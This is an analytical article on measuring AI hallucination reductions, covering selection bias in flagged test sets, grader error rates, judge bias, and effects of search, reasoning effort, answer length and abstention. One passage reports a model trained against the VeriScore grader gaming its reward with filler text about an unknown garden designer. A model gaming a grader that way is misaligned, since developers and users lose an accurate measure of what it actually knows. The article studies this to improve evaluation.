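Even without selection bias, a gain on hard prompts can be much larger than the gain in everyday use. Suppose hard prompts make up 5% of traffic and a new model halves their error rate, from 40% to 20%, while the error rate on everything else stays at 2%. The overall error rate falls from 3.9% (5% × 40% + 95% × 2%) to 2.9%, a relative reduction of about 26%, but the developer could truthfully report a 50% reduction on hard prompts.

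To estimate the overall reduction, multiply the reduction on the hard prompts by their share of all errors. In this example, they account for 2 of the original 3.9 percentage points, or about 51% of errors, and 51% of 50% is about 26%. The result changes a lot with the mix of traffic:

| Hard prompts as a share of traffic | Overall error rate before | Overall error rate after | Relative reduction |
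|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4% | 2.2% | 8% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.9% | 26% |
| 20% | 9.6% | 5.6% | 42% |

Requests that involve no facts don't affect the relative reduction, because they lower the error rate before and after by the same proportion. The gain shrinks only because people also encounter errors that the new model still makes. OpenAI doesn't report what share of everyday errors resemble the flagged ones, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation for ChatGPT.

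The example assumes that the new model is no better on ordinary prompts, which is probably too pessimistic. Sol and Luna improved about as much on fact-heavy conversations as on flagged ones, so their overall reduction may not be far below the announced one. But for July's version of Sol, GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6 models, the hallucination sections of the cards include a flagged set and no fact-heavy one.

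### Errors that users miss, and flags that are wrong

People can flag only the errors they notice. A resident of a small town will notice if a chatbot names the wrong mayor, and a cook will notice if a recipe fails. But people often ask chatbots about unfamiliar subjects, where an invented statistic may look as convincing as a real one. Many who do notice an error won't bother to report it. Flagged conversations therefore probably over-represent obvious errors and subjects users already know well.

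Suppose obvious and subtle errors are equally common in everyday use, but users flag 20 of every thousand obvious errors and only 1 of every thousand subtle ones. About 95% of the flags would then be for obvious errors. If a new model made half as many obvious errors and just as many subtle ones, errors on a test set built from those flags would fall by about 48%. Errors in everyday use would fall by only 25%, and most of the remaining errors would be subtle ones, which users are less likely to catch.

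OpenAI's other score, the share of answers with any error, is better at capturing mistakes that users overlook, because a grader that checks the whole answer can find a subtle mistake next to the one the user reported. But the test set leaves out conversations in which the user noticed nothing wrong, so the score misses any errors in those.

Users can also flag statements that are true. Someone who remembers last year's tax threshold might report the correct new one as an error. OpenAI says users "flagged" the conversations "as containing factual errors" but doesn't mention checking whether the users were right.

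A mistaken flag has little effect on the overall error rate, since it only adds a prompt that the old model answered correctly, at least on the disputed point. It has more effect on the rate of repeated errors, because an accurate model will repeat the true statement and be marked wrong. Suppose 10% of flags are wrong and both models always repeat the true statements behind them. If the new model halves its rate of repeating real errors, from 20% to 10%, the measured rate falls from 28% to 19%, a reduction of 32% instead of 50%. Mistaken flags therefore tend to make a gain on this score look smaller, which counters the tendency of selection to exaggerate it.

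### What flagged sets are good for

Flagged conversations have some advantages over benchmark prompts. Users wrote the prompts in them, often with missing context or a mistaken assumption that a benchmark author might not think to include. Each conversation also produced an error that somebody cared about enough to report. Programmers keep tests for old bugs so that they notice if one comes back, and chatbot developers can count repeated errors for the same reason. Grading should also be easier, because the grader looks for one known mistake instead of checking dozens of claims.

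High error rates also let developers compare models using fewer answers. At the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly 80 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 20%, but roughly 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 2% to 1%. OpenAI gives a similar reason for using its three sets, which it designed to give "a sensitive research signal over time". Such a set may be enough for a team choosing between two versions of a model, as long as the set doesn't favour either version.

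A developer can remove most of the selection bias. The simplest precaution is to run the old model again, which in the example reduces B's false advantage from 82% to 43%. To remove the rest, the developer has to take half the prompts from A's failures and half from B's. Both models would then make errors on about 25% of the prompts.

The public can't flag a model's errors before its release. Until then, the developer could use only flags from models older than both A and B, which works well only if A and B share about equally many weaknesses with those models. After the release, the developer could collect complaints about B and test both models on them. This would be a hard test for B, because the set would consist of its own failures. In the example, an equally accurate B would look much worse than A. But a B whose chance of error was 60% lower on every kind of prompt would still have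 the lower error rate, at 13% compared with 18.4% for A on the same prompts.

Balanced flags make the comparison between models fairer, but they don't show how often either model is wrong in everyday use. To measure that, the developer needs a random sample of conversations, including ones nobody complained about, or a replay of ordinary traffic with the new model. A random sample needs far more answers for the same precision, but it includes errors that users missed and represents each kind of prompt in proportion to its actual use. If the developer reports results from both the random sample and the flagged set, readers can see how much of the gain carries over.

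## How much do the grader's own mistakes distort a reported gain?

Even with a random sample of everyday conversations, a grader has to decide which claims are wrong, and it will mark some true claims as false and miss some false ones. If it makes these mistakes equally often for the old model and the new one, the reported gain will usually be smaller than the real one. If its mistakes depend on which model wrote the answer, it can also report a gain that doesn't exist.

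### From atomic facts to full documents

OpenAI's GPT-5 grader resembles earlier academic ones. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits biographies into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A biography's score is the share of these facts that Wikipedia supports. At first, people checked the facts, for about $4 per biography. In the automatic version, a program finds relevant Wikipedia passages and a language model uses them to judge whether each fact is true.

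Checking claims against Wikipedia is only as reliable as Wikipedia itself. Min and colleagues reviewed 30 claims that their annotators had marked as unsupported. In one case, Wikipedia contradicted itself about how many awards a producer had won for a film, and the chatbot had copied the wrong number. A grader that found only the sentence with that number would have marked the claim as supported. In three other cases, the annotators were wrong, typically because the fact wasn't on the person's own page.

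SAFE, a grader released in 2024 with the LongFact benchmark, uses Google instead. A language model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, runs five searches, and decides whether the results support the claim. This covers many more subjects, but Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, point out that SAFE works from the snippets on the results page rather than the full documents. A true claim can fail if the evidence is in a table or a footnote. Snippets can also mislead. In an example from *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, SAFE concluded from repetitive search results that the film *City of God* had received 50 Academy Award nominations, when it had received four.

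Fan and colleagues built a grader that opens the documents, including PDFs. After each search, a language model decides whether it has enough evidence or should search again. The grader then selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and checks that the cited source exists and that it supports the claim. The second check matters because a model can cite a real paper but invent its contents. One model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said the benchmark covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that don't change over time.

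Opening documents doesn't help if the claim lost its meaning when the grader extracted it. For example, a function defined earlier in a coding answer looks invented to a grader that searches for it online, so Fan and colleagues grade coding answers whole. Extraction is also inconsistent. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tested VeriScore, a grader that extracts only checkable claims and looks for support on the web. When they ran it twice on the same answers, the two lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of the answers. VeriScore also extracted bare song titles as claims and counted near-duplicate claims separately.

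VeriScore labels a true claim "unsupported" if it can't find evidence for it, the same label it gives false claims, so its scores depend heavily on which sources it checks. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the models changed. This is a reason for caution about everyday use, where people ask about local businesses and last week's events as well as notable people. A grader that treats missing evidence as an error will count more errors there even if the model is just as accurate.

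### How often graders and people agree

To test their grader, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check the claims in ten answers to research questions, about 120 claims in all. They then compared three automatic graders with the students' consensus:

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the cited source is real | Agreement on whether it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
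| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |
| OpenAI's web search with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |

All three graders were good at spotting invented sources but worse than the students at judging what a source supports. Reading full documents probably helps, although the gap between SAFE and HalluHard's grader is only about seven claims.

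People agreed with OpenAI's grader on 75% of GPT-5's claims. When the company inspected the disagreements by hand, it found that the grader tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the people did. That is plausible, because checking facts is tedious and people miss things. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, had a similar result. Fact-checkers reviewed over 200 claims that an AI judge had marked false and experts had marked true, and in 60% of them the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous. For example, the judge correctly rejected a claim that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained. But the other 40% were presumably false alarms, and the review didn't cover errors that the judge had missed.

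Experts often disagree with each other too. The experts in *NewsBench* scored only 0.39 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, mostly because some applied the standard more strictly than others. In a separate audit of 300 claims, two of the researchers on *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled.

A single agreement figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of claims. If 5% of claims are wrong, a useless grader that passes everything will agree with a perfect checker 95% of the time. OpenAI's 75% agreement figure probably doesn't come from a random sample of claims. On production-like prompts, the grader marked between 4.5% and 12.9% of each model's claims as wrong. If people mostly found fewer errors than the grader, they are unlikely to have disagreed with it on 25% of claims unless the sample had unusually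 many flagged or doubtful ones.

The accuracy of each kind of verdict is more useful to know. Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore had correctly judged 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so the evidence supported about a third of the claims it counted as errors. Wrongly rejected claims were clearly a larger problem in this sample than wrongly accepted ones. However, the researchers had picked about equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, so the percentages would differ for a model that makes fewer errors.

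### Why consistent mistakes hide part of a gain

The effect on an error rate depends on two properties of the grader. Sensitivity is the share of wrong claims that it catches, and specificity is the share of correct claims that it passes. The error rate it reports is then:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose that a new model halves the true rate of wrong claims from 4% to 2%, and that the grader flags 90% of wrong claims (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of correct ones (its specificity). For every hundred claims from the old model, the grader flags 3.6 wrong ones and about 2.9 correct ones, so the observed error rate is 6.5%. For the new model, it flags 1.8 wrong claims and again about 2.9 correct ones, so the observed rate is 4.7%. The observed rate falls by only 27%, although the true rate falls by half.

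False alarms cause all of this shrinkage. They come from correct claims, which hardly become more common when the error rate falls from 4% to 2%, so they add nearly the same amount to both scores. Missed errors have no such effect as long as the grader misses the same share for both models: without false alarms, the observed rates would be 3.6% and 1.8%, which is still a 50% reduction. The lower the true rates, the more of the gain disappears:

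| True error rate | Observed error rate | Observed reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 10% | 20.4% to 11.7% | 43% |
| 10% to 5% | 11.7% to 7.4% | 37% |
| 4% to 2% | 6.5% to 4.7% | 27% |
| 1% to 0.5% | 3.9% to 3.4% | 11% |

When only 2% of a model's claims are false, about 62% of the claims that this grader flags are correct. A grader that was good enough for an old model may therefore be too inaccurate for newer ones.

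*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula in terms of accuracy and shows that an imperfect grader makes weak models look more accurate than they are and strong models less accurate. With the grader in the example, a model looks worse than it is if its true error rate is below about 23%, and better if it is above.

Some published gains may therefore be too modest. If OpenAI's grader had the sensitivity and specificity in the example, the reported rates of 12.7% for o3 and 4.5% for gpt-5-thinking would correspond to true rates of about 11.1% and 1.7%, a reduction of 85% instead of 65%. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how accurate that grader was, and it may have produced fewer false alarms than the one in the example. Fan and colleagues report error rates as low as about 1% for GPT-5 models on LongFact without web browsing.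 The false-alarm rate in such a test can't be much higher than 1%, because false alarms count towards the observed rate.

A low observed error rate doesn't put the same limit on missed errors. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checking the work of a deployed transaction agent detected only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. Even if such a judge reported a 0% error rate, we could infer almost nothing about the true rate. Sensitivity therefore matters for estimating how many errors remain, even though it has little effect on the relative reduction.

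### How a grader can create a false gain

So far the grader has been equally accurate on both models. Suppose instead that two models each get 4% of their claims wrong, but the grader's specificity is 97% for the old model and 98.5% for the new one. The observed error rates are 6.5% and 5.0%, so errors seem to have fallen by 22%. If specificity stayed at 97% and sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, the false gain would be smaller, at about 19%. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 24 to 1 in this example, so a small change in specificity has a large effect on the observed error rate.

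Writing style could easily cause such a change. A new model might put full names and dates in every sentence, which makes its true claims easier to find online, or link to pages that the grader can open. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) describes how features of style such as length, a polite tone and references to authoritative sources can sway a judge. A grader that checks one claim at a time should be less affected by tone than one that scores a whole answer. But OpenAI's published instructions also give the grader the original answer, so style could still have some influence.

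*FActScore* contains direct evidence that a grader's accuracy can depend on which model it grades, although the models are now old. Min and colleagues compared human verdicts with automatic ones for ChatGPT, which wrote biographies from memory, and Perplexity's chatbot, which searched the web and often copied what it found:

| Grader | Unsupported facts, ChatGPT | Unsupported facts, Perplexity | Change from ChatGPT to Perplexity |
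|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.7% | 28.5% | 32% lower |
| ChatGPT, with Wikipedia passages | 34.9% | 27.7% | 21% lower |
| A LLaMA model, with Wikipedia passages and a second check | 41.3% | 38.4% | 7% lower |
| A LLaMA model, with Wikipedia passages | 24.6% | 28.4% | 15% higher |

The last grader scored Perplexity almost exactly right but was so lenient towards ChatGPT that it reversed the ranking. *FActScore* reports an error rate below 2% for its automatic grading. That figure is the difference between the human and automatic overall scores, using the best grader for each chatbot. The grader may get fewer than 98% of individual claims right, because false alarms and missed errors can cancel out in an overall score.

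Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar reversal with newer models on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge scored it 12.7 points below Qwen and another 11.5 points below. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when Qwen had written them. This is an extreme case, since the judges were barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, and a grader with good web evidence should do better. Still, both judges ranked the less accurate model higher, so a second automatic grader doesn't always reveal the first one's mistake.

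Developers often use one of their own models to grade another, and the grader might favour answers from its own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that some judges, including GPT and Claude models, gave higher scores to answers from their own family even after controlling for answer quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) links this kind of preference to writing style and to the data used in the later stages of training. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), which compared judges' scores with human scores for the same answers, detected no family preference in any of three model families. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), which had models grade factual answers as right or wrong, found relatively little self-preference. In Fiedler's biology test, one of the judges that underrated Gemma 3 was a Gemma model.

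Shared misconceptions may distort factual grading more than favouritism does. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judge models graded other models' answers by comparing them with their own. They overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. They also underestimated stronger models, whose correct answers they sometimes rejected.

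OpenAI used o3 to grade both gpt-5-thinking and o3 itself on GPT-5's public prompts, which may have made the new model's gain look smaller. The grader would have missed any of o3's errors that came from misconceptions they shared. A grader based on the new model would be biased the other way, making the gain look larger. Web access should reduce either effect because the grader can look up a fact instead of relying on what it learned in training.

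A developer can also train a model against the same grader that later measures it, which rewards the model for whatever the grader accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. Amatya and colleagues examined a method that rewards a model for claims that VeriScore marks as supported. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model trained this way wrote that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The factual part of its reward was 0.93, out of a maximum just under 1, so a model could raise its score without telling the user anything more about the subject. Other models that wrote at length produced about as much of this filler, so the study doesn't show that the training increased it.

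One precaution is to use a different grader for the final test. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which introduced that training method, used a small Llama model to compute the reward and the much stronger GPT-4o for the final test. This makes it harder for a model to raise its score by exploiting the small grader's quirks. However, both graders followed VeriScore's procedure, which gives credit for irrelevant claims, so the study also measured whether the answers were helpful.

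### Correcting the score with human labels

If a developer knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the first example, this turns 6.5% and 4.7% back into 4% and 2%. To estimate the two properties, Lee and colleagues have people label a sample of answers that the judge has also graded. Their margin of error reflects the size of both the test and this sample.

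That sample has to be large when errors are rare. If the developer in the example assumed a specificity of 96% instead of 97%, the corrected reduction would be 70% instead of 50%. At 98%, it would be 39%. To estimate a specificity of 97% to within one percentage point, the developer would need human labels for about 1,100 correct claims. Real samples are often much smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction in a study of peer reviews, after measuring specificity on 94 cases. The judge got 91 right, which is consistent with a specificity from about 91% to 99%.

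The developer should also measure the grader's accuracy separately on each model. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than the model it was compared with, but the grader scored it 12.7 points lower. Applying the same correction to both models widened that false deficit to 33 points. Another method, PPI++, starts from human verdicts on a sample of each model's answers, then uses the grader's verdicts on the full test to make the estimate more precise. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with margins of error, and make weaker claims when those figures differ between models. OpenAI's 75% agreement figure is a single number, so readers can't use it to correct the GPT-5 results.

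When false alarms are the main problem, a simpler remedy is to have people check every claim the grader flags. In the first example, with 10,000 claims from each model, they would check 648 claims from the old model and 474 from the new one. They would confirm 360 errors from the old model and 180 from the new one, which recovers the true 50% reduction. The checkers shouldn't know which model wrote a claim, and a second person should review the difficult claims, since people make mistakes too.

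This works only if the grader misses the same share of each model's errors. To check that, people would have to review claims the grader passed, and very few of those are wrong. The old model's 9,352 passed claims would include 40 errors, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about four.

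## How do search, reasoning effort, answer length and abstention change the score?

Even a perfect grader can judge only the answers a model gave under the test's conditions. The developer decides whether the model can search the web, how long it reasons, and what instructions it gets about answer length and guessing. Changing these settings can move a score as much as switching to a new model, and users often get different settings from those used in the test.

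### Search

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, shows how much search can matter. *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) says that people wrote questions with a single answer that doesn't change over time, and a second person had to find the same answer independently. OpenAI estimates that about 3% of the items are still faulty, so small differences near 100% mean little. Most questions also had to be ones that GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5 answered incorrectly, which biases the test against those two models, just as a set of complaints is biased against the model people complained about. In the GPT-5 system card, GPT-4o's accuracy was only two percentage points below gpt-5-main's (44% and 46%), and the selection of questions could account for that difference.

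Without search, gpt-5-thinking got 55% of SimpleQA questions right. In September 2025, OpenAI wrote that some models reach "near 100% accuracy" on the test, presumably by searching, since the people who wrote the questions found the answers online. If so, search can add about 40 percentage points, while the change from o3 to gpt-5-thinking added one.

Search also helps with longer answers. According to an article on Human Progress, GPT-5 with browsing got 0.8% of its claims about people and places wrong on LongFact, compared with 5.1% for o3. GPT-5 did worse without browsing. Asai, a researcher quoted in the article, says GPT-5 without internet access fabricated or garbled half as many citations as GPT-4o but still got 39% of them wrong. A student who asked for references with search turned off would still have to check every one.

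Search is on by default in ChatGPT, but companies that build their own software on the same models through OpenAI's API have to turn it on themselves. A homework app built on GPT-5 might therefore answer without searching, and a test with search would overstate its accuracy. A test without search, like SimpleQA, can understate ChatGPT's accuracy.

A chatbot that can search doesn't always do so. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. One correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, but all three made something up, apparently without searching. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth".

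The error rate in a product depends on how often the model searches. Suppose a model gets 40% of obscure questions wrong from memory and 5% wrong with search. If it uses search on 60% of them, it gets 19% wrong overall. If an update raises that share to 90%, the error rate falls to 8.5%, a relative reduction of 55%, although the model's error rates with and without search are unchanged. A test that always forces or always forbids search would show no change.

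### Reasoning effort

The reasoning effort setting controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers. GPT-5.5 has five levels, from none to extra high. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI plots results across effort levels instead of giving one score per model, so readers can see both what a model can do and how much reasoning it needs.

The lowest settings on these curves account for the vast majority of ChatGPT usage. Long reasoning is slow and can be expensive. Kalai and colleagues spent $2,779 running four models on SimpleQA's short questions, and attributed the high cost to reasoning. Users also may not know which setting they have. GPT-5 launched with a router designed to respond to phrases such as "think hard about this", so two people asking the same question in different words could get different amounts of reasoning.

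A result at maximum effort may therefore describe answers that few people see. Suppose the old model gets 8% of claims wrong at low effort and 4% at maximum effort, while the new one gets 5% and 2% wrong. Errors fall by 50% at maximum effort but by only 38% at low effort, where the typical user still gets 5% of claims wrong from the new model. A careless comparison of the new model at maximum effort with the old one at low effort would show a 75% reduction. Testing at maximum effort can also understate gains, as it would have for GPT-6 Astra on flagged conversations, where the gains were largest when the model reasoned little.

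Scores can also differ when a model runs at the API's default settings. Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5 on SimpleQA with every setting at its default, through an outside service that passes prompts to many companies' models. GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI had reported 55% for gpt-5-thinking. With 4,326 questions, chance explains only about 1.5 points either way. The gap may come from the level of reasoning, a different grader or a different version of the model. At six points, it is several times larger than the gain in accuracy from o3 to gpt-5-thinking.

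More reasoning can also change how often a model declines to answer. On SimpleQA, OpenAI found that its early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, left more questions unanswered than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. OpenAI suggests that the reasoning models may have used their reasoning to recognize what they didn't know. A model tested at high reasoning effort can therefore give fewer wrong answers partly because it answers fewer questions.

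### Answer length

A shorter answer has fewer chances to contain an error, so researchers use two measures to distinguish brevity from better knowledge. Precision is the share of an answer's claims that are correct, or one minus the claim-level error rate. Recall is the share of expected facts that the answer includes.

Nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in an answer about, say, the history of Lisbon. LongFact's creators therefore replaced the list with a target number of correct claims, K, and combined the two measures into a score called F1@K:

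precision = correct claims ÷ all claims

recall = correct claims ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The score is low if either precision or recall is low, so a model can't do well by writing one safe sentence or by filling pages with guesses. But the choice of K can decide which model wins. Compare a short answer that makes 20 claims, 19 of them correct, with a long one that makes 40 claims, 34 of them correct:

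| Target number of correct claims (K) | F1@K of the short answer | F1@K of the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 92% |
| 40 | 63% | 85% |

The same reversal could happen with real models. If every answer had the average number of claims in OpenAI's production-like test, gpt-5-main would beat GPT-4o at K = 6 and lose to it at K = 10. Neither value of K suits everyone, since a person checking a date wants one fact and a person preparing a lecture may want fifty. F1@K also counts any correct claim towards recall, so obvious or irrelevant facts raise the score, and omitting an important warning doesn't lower it if the answer has enough other facts.

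HealthBench, OpenAI's test of answers about health, checks answers against a list of criteria, so it can take omissions into account. It has the opposite problem with length: a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, even if the extra text is of little use to the reader. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI corrects for this. Answers of 2,000 characters keep their score, longer ones lose points and shorter ones gain them. On HealthBench Professional, which covers uses by clinicians, the formula is:

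adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

Correcting for answer length lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 3.6 points, from 64.1 to 60.5, because its answers averaged 3,228 characters. GPT-5.5 wrote longer answers and lost 5.4 points, from 57.2 to 51.8. The correction increased Sol's lead from 6.9 points to 8.7.

It makes a bigger difference on the original HealthBench, where OpenAI deducts 2.99 points per 500 characters:

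| Model | Raw score | Average length in characters | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 |

Of the eight models in the card, GPT-5.1 had the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. From GPT-5.5 to Sol, the raw score fell by almost 3 points, but the adjusted score rose slightly.

OpenAI publishes the raw score, the average length and the adjusted score, so readers can undo the correction if they disagree with it. The 2,000-character starting point hardly matters, because a different one would move every model's score by the same amount. The size of the penalty matters much more. It ranges from 0.20 to 3.92 points per 500 characters across the four versions of HealthBench, so a developer can't just apply one version's penalty to another test.

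Developers could make a similar correction to the share of answers with an error. Suppose the old model gets 3% of its claims wrong and makes 10 claims per answer, while the new one gets 2% wrong and makes 15. If errors are independent, about 26% of either model's answers contain an error, so the new model seems no better. At 10 claims per answer, the new model's rate would be about 18%, a relative reduction of about 30%. The corrected figure is better for judging whether the model has become more accurate, but people would still receive the longer answers, about 26% of which would contain an error.

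Test answers may also differ in length from the ones people get in everyday use. LongFact's prompts call for detailed answers, while a ChatGPT user may ask for two sentences. Companies that build on the API can add instructions about length. An update that makes a model more conversational can also change how many claims it makes without changing its factual knowledge.

### Abstention

OpenAI argued in 2025 that scoring models only on accuracy encourages them to guess. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom work or worked at OpenAI, developed the argument in *Nature* the following year. Some facts follow no pattern and appear only once in the training data, such as a birthday mentioned in a single obituary. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that a model that has completed only the first stage of training, learning to predict text, will get at least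 about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contain no errors. Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but a test that counts only correct answers gives no credit for that.

The incentive follows from a short calculation. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score from guessing is *p* − L(1 − *p*). Guessing pays only if this is above zero, which means that *p* has to be higher than L ÷ (1 + L):

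| Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score from a guess that is 60% likely to be right | Guessing pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.6 | 75% |
| 9 | −3.0 | 90% |

When a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, a random guess at a birthday scores better on average than "I don't know", even though it has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in each question, to make clear when a guess is worthwhile.

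They also tested a simple way to reduce wrong answers. A model answers each question twice, then checks whether its two answers agree. If they don't, it abstains. The table shows how this affected four models on SimpleQA, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% to 61% | 28% to 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% to 42% | 44% to 14% |
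| Grok 4 | 49% to 36% | 47% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% to 34% | 30% to 20% |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, which had already been abstaining on about a third of the questions. A developer could truthfully report 68% fewer wrong answers from GPT-5 even though the model had learned no new facts. On a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy, the same change would lower GPT-5's score by 7 points.

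This shows that the two measures can conflict, but it doesn't show that developers have rejected such methods to protect their accuracy scores. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini, which abstained far more often than o4-mini and was slightly less accurate. Abstaining also deprives users of some correct answers.

The wording of the prompt can matter even more. When Kalai and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini the SimpleQA questions without mentioning the scoring, it got 16% right and 21% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. When they told it that abstaining would earn nothing, the same model got 22% right and 77% wrong, almost four times as many wrong answers. Assuming its earlier answers stayed the same, only about 9% of its extra guesses were correct.

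Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for wrong answers when they ask a chatbot something. But users sometimes write things like "just give me your best guess", and a company may give its assistant hidden instructions always to be helpful. A low error rate from a test in which the model was free to abstain may not hold in either case.

### Why the most accurate model can have a high "hallucination rate"

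Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, runs a factual knowledge benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which is different from the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

SimpleQA results show how far apart these measures can be. The first two columns below come from Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page that collects benchmark scores, and the last two follow from them:

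| Model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of questions it answered | Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 42% | 89% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 74% | 35% |

The model gpt-5-thinking has by far the highest hallucination rate of the three by Artificial Analysis's definition, even though it is the most accurate and the answers it gives are the most likely to be right. The smallest model has a much lower rate because it abstains on more than half the questions, but about three in four of the answers it gives are wrong.

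A model's hallucination rate can rise when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 40%, because it answered 20 of the 50 questions it didn't get right. If an improved version also answers 20 of the 30 abstained questions correctly, it gets 70 right and still only 20 wrong, but its rate rises to 67% (20 of 30).

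At its release, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on AA-Omniscience, 57% according to the newsletter writer karozieminski. Its hallucination rate was 86%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 86% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. It therefore answered about 37% of all questions wrongly and abstained on only 6%. Claude Opus 4.7's hallucination rate was 36%, so it answered at most 36% of all questions wrongly. The two models' shares of wrong answers could therefore differ by much less than their hallucination rates do.

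OpenAI's rate was lower by autumn. Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Argon can't have answered more than 4% of all questions wrongly. Astra would have to answer about 93% of them correctly to be sure of matching that. The Google models clearly abstain more readily, but the rates alone don't show how many correct answers they give.

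When GPT-5.5 came out in April, a user on the forum Hacker News complained about its 86% rate on AA-Omniscience. Another user, tedsanders, who wrote in the same discussion "I work at OpenAI", replied with "a few biased defenses". According to tedsanders, the test runs without web search, although OpenAI trains its models to use it, and gives little credit to an answer that admits doubt. A model can also improve its score by asking a clarifying question, tedsanders argued, even if it would make something up after the user replied. The reply also cited OpenAI's internal test on ChatGPT prompts that had previously led to hallucinations, where the models had been "improving substantially from 5.2 to 5.4 to 5.5".

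ChatGPT can search, which is a good reason not to treat the 86% from AA-Omniscience as its error rate. The result is still relevant when the model doesn't search or finds nothing useful, because it suggests that GPT-5.5 will usually answer anyway.

The objection about hedging applies to SimpleQA too. If a model names the right footballer but adds that a second player may also have scored, the grader marks the answer wrong, even if the answer is marked as uncertain. Hedges help users only if they reflect how likely the model is to be wrong, so this grading may be less harsh than it seems. When OpenAI asked its models in 2024 to state their confidence in their SimpleQA answers, the stated confidence was consistently higher than the models' accuracy.

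The internal improvement is smaller when measured per answer. If tedsanders was referring to the flagged set in the GPT-5.5 system card, the share of answers with an error fell by only 3%.

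## Can reported gains be compared across releases and companies?

OpenAI has reported factuality gains since 2023, and it is tempting to combine them into one long decline in errors. These are some of its main comparisons:

| Release | Compared with | Prompts | Search | What OpenAI measured | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-3.5 | Internal adversarial test | Off | Test score | 40% higher |
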